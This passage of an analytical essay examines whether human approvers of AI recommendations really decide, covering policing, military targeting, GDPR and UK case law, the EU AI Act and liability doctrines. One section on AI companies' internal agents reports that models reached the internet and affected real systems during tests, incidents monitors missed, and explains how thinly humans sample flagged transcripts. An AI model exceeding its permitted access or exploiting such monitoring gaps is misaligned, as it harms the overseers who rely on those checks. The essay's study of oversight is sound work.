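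An acceptance rate of 95% is weaker evidence than it seems that the officer approves recommendations without using her own judgment, because she enters most of the information the software uses. If she records that the man owns a gun and has threatened to kill the woman, the score should match her assessment more often than an outsider's opinion would. Her judgment may therefore have shaped the outcome before she saw the recommendation, but only if the questionnaire asks about whatever makes the case dangerous.

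The newspaper also reported on a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after the system had assessed them. The system had scored 55 of them as negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but so many women receive low scores that some of the killings would be among them even if the scores were good, so the figure can't be read as an error rate. To find out whether officers defer too much, someone would need to know how often a careful officer reading the same file without the score would have chosen a higher risk level. The figures are consistent with automation bias but don't establish it, and they contain no evidence that officers are punished for disagreeing with the score or overruled when they do.

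Officials credit VioGén with helping police protect women and reducing repeat attacks. In early 2025, Spain introduced a revised version that removed the lowest risk level. That should help women whom the old system would have assigned to that level, whether or not officers have become more willing to disagree with the software.

### A disputed targeting system

The reports on Lavender, an Israeli military system, rest on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose interviews the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army used it despite knowing that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Some said that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was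 a man.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the conditions in international law and the military's own rules.

According to the officers, the approver checked only whether the target was a man or a woman. If the system had marked someone by mistake, an officer would have stopped the strike on a woman but not on a man. The log would then contain some rejections, and anyone who saw only the rejection rate might take them as a sign of real scrutiny. Officers also described pressure from above to produce more targets, which could have discouraged closer checks. The military said that analysts judged each person separately. Records of how long each approval took and what evidence analysts opened beforehand could settle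 much of this disagreement, but the military provided none with its denial.

### How much people see of AI companies' own agents

AI companies now run large numbers of agents internally to write code and do research. People don't approve most of what these agents do. Other AI systems monitor the agents and flag suspicious activity, and a person looks at a small part of what they flag.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic treats oversight of its agents as one of three things worth reporting to the public. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, a further automated stage filters out false alarms, and AI control researchers manually review about 50 transcripts a week, or about one in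 2,000 of those flagged.

The share of all activity that people review is smaller still. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from Anthropic's statement that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. It estimates that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people review about one in every one to two million. For OpenAI, it infers from the company's published figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work went to review. The companies count different things, so Apollo's estimates don't show that either company is more careful.

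Reading only a tiny share of transcripts isn't necessarily a problem. If Anthropic's researchers read 50 random transcripts each week, or 2,600 a year, they would have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that affected one transcript in a thousand. For a problem that affected one in a million, the chance would be about 0.3%. Automated monitors are the only realistic way to find such rare events. But those monitors have already filtered the 50 transcripts that people actually see, so reading them reveals little about what the monitors missed.

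While looking for cases in which its models had reached the internet and affected real systems during tests, Anthropic missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It found them in August 2026 because it was assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, not because a monitor had flagged them. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years.

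Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers comparable to the tests outsiders have run on the automated monitors. They note that Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Starting a review quickly doesn't guarantee quick action either. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of alerts would lengthen the delay. Pistillo and colleagues point out that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 transcripts a week. In an emergency, though, a company would presumably bring in more reviewers.

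Nobody records the agents' unreviewed actions as human decisions, so this is not nominal sign-off. The term could apply to the larger decisions that people still sign, such as whether to deploy a new model. Pistillo and colleagues report that these remain under human control, but that AI agents help generate the test material and summarise and filter the results. The person who signs may therefore lack important evidence, like the claims reviewer whose summary left out the doctor's letter. Human code review has also become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This gives the company a reason to shorten each review or hand it to another AI.

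### The records nobody publishes

Of the five public cases, only Poland and Spain have a published figure for how often staff accepted or changed the recommendation, and neither figure has a measured error rate for the same decisions. Most deployers publish no such data and have little to gain from doing so, because a low override rate can lead to accusations that staff approve recommendations without checking them, while a high one suggests that the deployer bought a bad system.

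Public knowledge therefore depends on leaks, lawsuits, deaths and campaigners. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are an exception, but the company had a product change to justify. The other sources show that some sign-offs are empty, but they are a poor guide to how many. Journalists have little to investigate in an office whose approvers catch the AI's errors, or in one that approves everything unread if the people it harms never learn that a machine made the recommendation.

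## How data protection and AI law test for human involvement

Courts and regulators can make a deployer produce records it would rather keep private. In Europe they also have a reason to examine what the approver did, because the rights of the person affected can depend on it. If an algorithm denies a patient's claim, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may entitle the patient to contest the decision and to learn how the algorithm works. The patient may lose both rights if a human made the decision with the algorithm's help.

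### Why "solely" matters

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, treated this as a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

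If the claims reviewer's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply. Otherwise, the insurer has been making automated decisions about sick people and must fit within one of the exceptions. The insurer therefore has a reason to employ someone to click, whether or not she reads anything.

Guidelines from European data protection authorities, as summarised by Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, say that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Thomas Helbing's practitioner commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, adds that the person must actually use the power to review the result on its merits. A reviewer who agrees with the AI would presumably meet this condition if they had read the file, but not if they merely could have.

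Helbing also points out that the right to human intervention has no further purpose once a person has reviewed the result. That makes sense if the review was real, but otherwise the patient loses her right to a human review without having had one.

### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to delete some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

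If SCHUFA had been right, OQ might never have got an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The CJEU thought this would leave a gap in legal protection. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

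Under the ruling, another company can be treated as the real decision-maker, rather than the person who signs. If an insurer buys its scores from an outside vendor and its reviewers nearly always follow them, the vendor may be making automated decisions of its own. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends to an insurer that runs its own model, because that insurer has the information a patient would ask for, and so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise in the same way.

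Whether a score is really a decision is also open to doubt. A December 2023 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. The court didn't examine what bank staff did when reviewing applications. Staff may have followed the scores without thinking or judged each applicant carefully. Near-total agreement with the scores can't show which they did, and the override figures from Poland and Spain have the same limitation.

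This matters less for OQ, who wanted to know how the score worked. A score that predicts nearly every refusal seems worth explaining even if the bank's staff are careful. But the ruling doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular loan officer decided anything.

The court returned to automated credit decisions in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade secrets*, the case concerned what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision. The case therefore bears more on what people can learn about an automated decision than on how much human involvement stops a decision from counting as automated.

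### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human part of a decision more closely in April 2023. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently deactivated their accounts. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's defence that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its operational risk team then took the final step. Uber said its internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

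As described, this process was better than the claims office's, where only one person looks at most claims. But the court held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked these drivers for their side. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement from the organisation that brought the cases in support of the drivers, quotes the court as saying that Uber had also failed to make clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court didn't think their involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

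The remaining driver had been interviewed before Uber deactivated his account, and the court accepted that a human had probably intervened in his case.

Uber lost because it couldn't show what its risk team had done with the files, which seems fair, since only Uber had the records. The team may have studied each file carefully, but the court didn't find out. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that the court had no examples or figures for temporarily blocked drivers whom the team had contacted before deciding whether to make the block permanent. A few such cases, especially ones in which drivers got their accounts back, would have been much better evidence than a protocol.

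An interview is useful evidence because it can bring out facts the software doesn't have, such as that a patient lives alone and can't manage the stairs. But an interview can be a formality. If the reviewer phoned every patient just to read out the date on which payment would stop, the insurer would have a record of personal contact, but the patients would be no better off. A court could ask how often the interviews changed the outcome.

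The interview also meant that the driver who got one had no right to learn how the software had assessed him, because the court limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for such information although the decision wasn't fully automated. The Austrian approach seems better for patients. If the AI's summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the patient is in the best position to notice, and she needs to know what the AI relied on even if a reviewer read the summary carefully.

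In related rulings on the same day, the court ordered Uber and another ride company, Ola, to disclose more about how they used drivers' data. Ola, for example, had to provide information about its "fraud probability scores". Worker Info Exchange quotes the court's finding that Uber's pricing system affects drivers considerably when "taken as a whole", because each fare is one of a series of decisions that together determine a driver's income. By the same reasoning, an insurer that approved rehabilitation three days at a time might not be able to argue that each approval was too minor to count.

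In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties over its lack of transparency about the deactivations, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). A newer class action, summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human involvement or sign-off. The claimants cite a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour.

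### The UK test and what it found in recruitment

Article 22A of the UK GDPR now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that a human must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who just applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

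The ICO looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools, many of which score applicants on how well they fit the job. Most employers believed that these tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO's evidence indicated that, in practice, they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers facing many applications were often unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants.

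In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool labels applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red applicants received a solely automated decision. If 500 people applied and she properly considered 80, the other 420 would have received solely automated decisions, even though she clicked on all 500.

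Assessing human involvement in each decision, instead of in the workflow as a whole, is valuable because an employer could otherwise defend its process by describing how thoughtfully managers compare the best applicants. Rejected applicants are the least likely to have had a human read their application, though they have the most reason to want that.

The ICO also says that human involvement in designing a scoring system isn't enough, because it happens long before anyone decides anything about a particular person. The designers may still have much of the real authority over who gets hired, as a vendor does over claims, but none of them has considered whether the score is wrong for a particular applicant.

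UK employers can either automate a decision and apply the legal safeguards, or make sure that a human is meaningfully involved for every candidate. In a survey of 1,000 recruitment and HR professionals that the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. If the safeguards work, allowing employers to admit this seems better than encouraging them to add a manager who approves every rejection without considering it.

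California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency finalised in 2025, define human involvement in more detail. The human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, must review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A claims reviewer who reads only the AI's score and summary wouldn't meet the second requirement if the original medical file was relevant, even if she thought hard about what she read.

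### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR and the UK rules protect people when no human is involved in a decision. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment. Under Article 14, developers must design each of these systems so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

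Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto think this presumes "almost superhuman capacities" (*A Warm Body in the Loop*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). They worry that oversight will exist in name only if people have to monitor systems they don't fully understand or control. Article 14 acknowledges part of the problem by saying that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. But being aware of the bias in general won't let the claims reviewer identify which of her 396 approvals it affected.

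They also question whether the human should always be the standard, and suggest judging human involvement by evidence, possibly including error rates and the quality of decisions. Lawmakers tend to trust people because human mistakes are familiar, and this can protect a bad human practice from a better automated one.

Article 14 may not cover the claims office. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, which is different from deciding whether to pay a claim.

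Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, provisionally agreed on fixed new dates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement on Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the Council was ready to approve the text if Parliament adopted it at first reading. Parliament adopted its first-reading position on 16 June.

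Article 22 of the GDPR could also change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that a Commission proposal would stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states later dropped the change from an early compromise draft. In October 2026, they agreed on a negotiating position for the wider package of reforms, but talks can't begin until Parliament has settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

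Governments have had a similar debate about autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Many states and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control", while US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds checking that a target was a man, and neither phrase makes clear whether such a check counts as control or judgment.

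### Meaningful and effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) 2025 report tries to distinguish two qualities that these laws tend to treat as one. It calls oversight *meaningful* if a person is actively involved in a way that improves the system's decisions, and has the power and position to monitor the system properly. It calls oversight *effective* if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The EDPS makes clear that the report is not a legal interpretation.

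These definitions overlap, since both refer to better decisions. They are easier to tell apart if "meaningful" describes the overseer's role and "effective" describes the results. Suppose a reviewer with time, training and the final say carefully reads 100 claims. She overturns five wrong recommendations but also five right ones. Her involvement was meaningful in this sense, since her judgment changed ten outcomes, but not effective, because there are as many mistakes as before. It would still pass a legal test that considers only her role.

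Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. Most legal tests omit the last condition. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI without that design. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A claims reviewer who wants to save the insurer money could have full authority, read every file, and still approve wrongful denials.

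The EDPS also proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decisions are automated. The insurer would then have to assume that the reviewer won't catch the AI's errors, and plan for them.

### The tests compared

The table compares what each test requires of the approver. It leaves out the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned the score's influence, not the role of the person who received it.

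| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Influence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Can change the decision | Required | Considers all relevant data | Not specified | More than symbolic |
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO reads it | Can alter the decision, with discretion | Required | Must be enough to consider whether the result is appropriate | Not specified, but high volume is a warning sign | Real influence before the decision takes effect |
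| California | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Not specified | Not required beyond the authority to change it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can override or stop the system | Understands its abilities and limits | Can interpret the output | Not specified | Oversight should reduce risks |
| EDPS report | Can override the system | Expertise and training | Enough to evaluate the decision | Enough for a proper review | Better outcomes |

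On an ordinary day, the claims reviewer judges about 40 claims for herself and approves the other 360 unread. If a regulator assesses each decision separately, as the ICO does, she was meaningfully involved in the 40 but not in the 360. The EU guidelines and California's definition should give the same result. Article 14 is less demanding in this respect, because it mostly concerns what the system allows an overseer to do. A system that lets her open the file, understand the recommendation and override it could satisfy much of the article even if she opens no files that day.

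If her manager reinstates every recommendation she rejects, she should fail all five tests, because she can't really change a decision. The insurer could reply that the manager is human too, but that would help only if he reads the file and can depart from the AI's recommendation himself.

The tests work less well when an insurer caps overrides and a reviewer who has reached the cap approves a denial she thinks is wrong. She is competent, she has analysed all the relevant information, and the software still lets her click "override". California's definition would probably count this as human involvement. The ICO's requirement of discretion might not, but the ICO would have to know about the cap, because otherwise her record would look like that of a careful reviewer who agreed with the AI.

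All five could also miss the influence that Herdagdelen and colleagues measured, because the analysts in that study were qualified and had the final say. The EDPS recommends checking how uncritically people rely on a system, but a regulator that found the reviewers had authority, competence and access to information might see no reason to check.

### What a regulator can check

Some of these features are documented. The insurer's procedures and software permissions show whether a reviewer can override the AI, and its logs show whether anyone reversed her overrides. Training records show what she has learned about the system, so Uber made an avoidable mistake when it failed to explain its employees' qualifications. The system can also record whether she opened the medical file and for how long.

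Documents are much weaker evidence of whether she considered what she read. Uber's protocols told employees to analyse other facts, and the manager in the ICO's case study had learned to review every score. In both cases the instruction was good, but the deployer couldn't show that people had made real decisions. To measure her influence on outcomes, a regulator would need to compare her decisions with and without the AI's recommendation, or with the recommendation reversed. None of the tests requires a deployer to make this comparison.

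None of the legal tests directly covers the consequences an approver would face for refusing. The ICO's term "discretion" comes closest, since a reviewer who would lose her job for overriding the system too often has little discretion. The EDPS says explicitly that overseers can exercise agency only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system, but its report is advisory.

There is at least one exception elsewhere in EU law. The 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies such as Uber. It requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have authority to override them, and protects those people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A health insurer's claims reviewers wouldn't normally benefit, because the directive applies only to digital labour platforms.

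The tests don't cover whether reviewers are penalized for overriding the AI, though this would be easier to check than most of what they do cover. No document can prove that a reviewer paid attention to a file, but a cap on overrides has to appear somewhere for her to know about it, such as in a target, an appraisal form or an email from her manager. A regulator could ask for the rules on overrides and for the appraisals of the reviewers who overrode the AI most often. If the penalties are unwritten, it could compare what happened to those reviewers with what happened to colleagues who nearly always agreed with the AI.

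## Who answers when the signer did not decide

Suppose a regulator finds that the claims reviewer had no meaningful part in denying a patient's rehabilitation. The patient still needs someone to reverse the denial and pay for the harm. Under data protection law, another party can sometimes count as the decision-maker, as in the SCHUFA case, but that law mostly governs what the patient can find out and contest. Other branches of law have dealt for much longer with people who sign or carry out what someone else decided.

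### Looking behind the signature

In public law, an official with a power to decide must use their own judgment, and a court can quash a decision that someone else dictated. In *H Lavender & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good English farmland. The housing minister had the final say, but his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister didn't object. The agriculture minister did object, so the housing minister refused permission. The High Court quashed the refusal because the policy had in effect handed the decision to the agriculture minister.

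The housing minister refused without being ordered to. He had adopted a rule under which another person's objection always won, as his decision letter proved. He could have given the objection great weight if he had stayed willing to reject it. By the same reasoning, when managers in some Polish job centres prohibited advisers from overriding the profiling algorithm, the ban was strong evidence that the advisers weren't deciding. The legal rule against giving up a decision in this way doesn't normally cover private companies such as the claims reviewer's employer.

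Officials may still use help. An Australian minister had a personal power to replace tribunal decisions with more favourable ones, and told staff to pass on only requests that showed "unique or exceptional circumstances". According to the blog Administrative Law Matters, the High Court of Australia's judges agreed in 2023 that the minister could have requests sorted in some way, but the staff were applying the criteria that the minister was supposed to apply personally. Similarly, an AI that groups claims by type of treatment is only sorting them, but one that holds back claims it rates as weak is making part of the decision.

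The same court confirmed in 2024 that a minister can also rely on a summary in some circumstances. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* suggests that this principle assumes a professional, expert and independent public service. A reviewer can't assume that an AI summary has those qualities, especially if the vendor trained the system to reduce payouts.

American employment law deals with biased recommendations through the "cat's paw" doctrine, named after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist. On the version of the facts most favourable to him, his supervisor resented his military duties and gave him a warning for breaking a rule that didn't exist. Her boss then falsely told Linda Buck,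 the head of human resources, that Staub had violated the terms of the warning. Buck, who had nothing against reservists, looked through his file and fired him.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeal court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends to get the employee dismissed or otherwise penalised, and is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that result. Buck's judgment was also a cause, but an outcome can have several. Otherwise, the court pointed out, an employer could protect itself by keeping the official who fires people away from the supervisors and having her review the file. (It left a lower court to decide whether the hospital should get a new trial, because the jury's instructions hadn't quite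 matched this rule.)

The judges disagreed about how much an independent investigation should count. Justice Alito thought that an official who rubber-stamps a recommendation has delegated the decision to whoever made it, but he would have cleared an employer whose official investigated reasonably. The majority replied that an investigation that relies on the biased supervisor's facts delegates the fact-finding to that supervisor. This seems right for AI too, because a reviewer who checks a denial by rereading the AI's summary has tested the reasoning but not the facts.

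However, the doctrine requires someone with a motive. If a manager deliberately set a hiring tool to mark down reservists, the employer would probably be liable. But if the tool learned to mark them down from old hiring records, it may have done so without anyone intending it, and a reservist would need a different legal claim.

Criminal law can also hold a person responsible for a crime that someone else unknowingly carries out. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and her small son gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder and treated the boy as her "innocent agent". The rule applies when one person has a guilty intention and the person who acts does not. A reviewer would resemble the boy if she trusted a summary that someone had rigged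 to defraud patients, but not if she knew a denial was fraudulent and approved it anyway. Even then, duress could excuse her in an extreme case.

Under section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. Such a person can owe the duties of a director without joining the board. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that a person can be a shadow director even if the board keeps some discretion. Because the test depends on a habit of following instructions, the useful evidence is a series of communications and what the board did after each one.

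The Act makes an exception for professional advice, because relying on an expert is different from taking orders. A lawyer therefore doesn't become a shadow director just because the board always follows her advice. The AI's recommendations are closer to advice than the insurer's cap on overrides, which is an instruction, even though the reviewer follows the AI on 396 of 400 claims and this looks like habitual obedience.

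None of these rules was designed for AI approvers, but each has a rough equivalent in the claims office:

| Rule | Proof that someone else decided | Closest match in the claims office | Consequence if the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | The official treated another's view as decisive | After four overrides, the reviewer has to accept whatever the AI recommends | A court quashes the decision |
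| Cat's paw | A biased supervisor intended the outcome and helped cause it | A manager sets the AI to score a group he dislikes more harshly | The employer pays |
| Innocent agency | Someone intended a crime and used a person who didn't know about it | Someone rigs the AI's summaries to defraud patients | The person who rigged them is guilty |
| Shadow director | The directors regularly followed the person's instructions | Reviewers regularly keep to an executive's cap | The person giving instructions takes on a director's duties |

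### Tracing one denial

Suppose an executive lowered the cutoff for denials from 60 to 50 in the spring, so the AI now recommends denying a hip patient's claim that it scores at 54. On a typical day, 30 of the reviewer's 400 claims score between 50 and 60. She judges about one claim in ten for herself, so she reads three of those 30, and the other 27 are denied because of the new cutoff. The executive changes 27 outcomes that day without opening a file, while the reviewer usually changes four.

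The operations manager who set the quota is also responsible for those 27 denials, because the quota left the reviewer no time to read most files. If the hip patient's file was one of the three she read, and she disagreed with the AI but had no overrides left, whoever wrote the override policy decided the outcome. The denial rests on her own judgment only if she read the file and agreed with the AI.

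The vendor may have supplied the cutoff of 50 as a default. It would then share responsibility for the outcome, but the insurer still chose to use the default and could have tested it first.

A patient's lawyer would want to know who approved each setting and what they knew when they did. The executive may have seen an estimate of the savings, while the data team knew the error rate and the operations manager knew that the reviewers had no time to read. Each could say they knew only part of this. In *Staub*, the US Supreme Court noted that courts disagree about whether a claimant can combine one employee's malicious state of mind with another's harmful act. Negligence often fits the claims office case better, because the patient only has to show that the insurer failed to take reasonable care, not that anyone meant to harm her.

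### Whether anyone decided at all

Sometimes the organisation itself argues that there was no decision, as the Australian tax office did in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. After some phone calls, a tax officer keyed information into a computer template, which produced a letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. The officer sent the letter without reading it.

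Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest and waived only part of it. The officer testified that he hadn't decided anything about the interest and hadn't thought he had the authority to waive that much, though he had it.

Two of the three judges accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt, but they still ruled against Pintarich. In their view, a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it, and nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. They conceded that the result might seem unfair but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

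Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand it as a decision. In his view, an agency shouldn't be able to disown a letter because what its officer thought differed from what the letter said. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", and he doubted that such cases would stay rare, because automated systems increasingly make decisions without human thought.

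Pintarich might have done better with other arguments, such as that the letter was a contract or that the tax office had to honour it because he had relied on it. He raised these only on appeal, and all three judges thought that was too late. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018). A commentator on the institute's blog called the legal niceties "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system.

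Unlike the tax officer, who didn't know what his letter said, the claims reviewer knows that her click will deny the claim, even if she hasn't read the file. A court following the majority could therefore find that she reached a conclusion, which was to do what the AI recommended. If the system sent out denials with no human involved, the majority's test would be much harder to satisfy.

Kerr's approach seems better for the people affected. Under the majority's test, an organisation can escape a promise it regrets by calling the approver to testify that she wasn't thinking. Under Kerr's approach, the promise stands as a decision until someone successfully challenges it. A patient could likewise accept that a denial was a decision and challenge it on the ground that nobody had considered her file.

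### Whether the AI can be the one who decides

Determining an outcome is different from being answerable for it. Whoever is answerable owes the patient an explanation and can face a demand for compensation or punishment. In one sense the AI already decides most of the reviewer's claims, since the opposite recommendation would have produced the opposite outcome. In the farm trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, a coin flip likewise determined most of the analysts' choices, and it would make no sense to hold the coin responsible.

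The law can recognise an automated decision without making the machine answerable. Kerr pointed to an Australian statute on business names that treats a computer program's decisions as those of a government agency. Nobody has to pretend that an official considered each name, and an applicant who objects knows to challenge the agency.

A more radical option is to make AI systems legal persons, as companies are. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raises this option in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), but the paper makes no proposals for reform. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the commission as saying it was "not clear presently" that any AI system was advanced enough, but that lawmakers would probably consider the idea more often if the technology progressed quickly.

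Making the AI a legal person wouldn't help the hip patient unless it had money or insurance to pay her. An insurer could use the AI's legal status to limit its own losses, by giving the AI a small fund and directing every complaint there. The executive who lowered the cutoff would then have less reason to worry about the results.

People support such a reform partly because they fear that nobody will be liable without it. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the commission thinks that autonomous systems could cause harm for which no person is legally responsible. Some philosophers argue that these "responsibility gaps" are unavoidable because no one can predict what a learning system will do. Others think that negligence and recklessness cover nearly all such cases. The claims office example supports the second view, since an insurer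 can measure that its AI gets 5% of claims wrong even if it cannot predict which ones.

Public law is less settled. SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that it remains unclear whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. In April 2026, New Zealand's government asked for a review of similar issues, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

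### The nearest human

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

Elish, an anthropologist, studied well-known accidents and how the media covered them. In the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them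 little practice at flying by hand and returned control at a very difficult moment.

MIT Technology Review likens the crash of flight 447 to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The settlement complicates Chiodo and colleagues' claim that the driver bore both criminal and civil liability. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

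These people did make mistakes. The driver was allegedly watching a television programme, and the pilots pulled the plane's nose up when they should have lowered it. Elish argues that they took more of the blame than their control warranted. Her examples are famous accidents, so they can't show how often this happens, and an ordinary claims office may never attract enough attention for anyone to be blamed publicly.

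Organisations can also put a person in the loop for this purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe nine roles that a human may fill:

- correcting the system's errors and biases, or fitting its results to unusual cases
- taking over or stopping the system when it fails
- giving reasons that make a decision more acceptable
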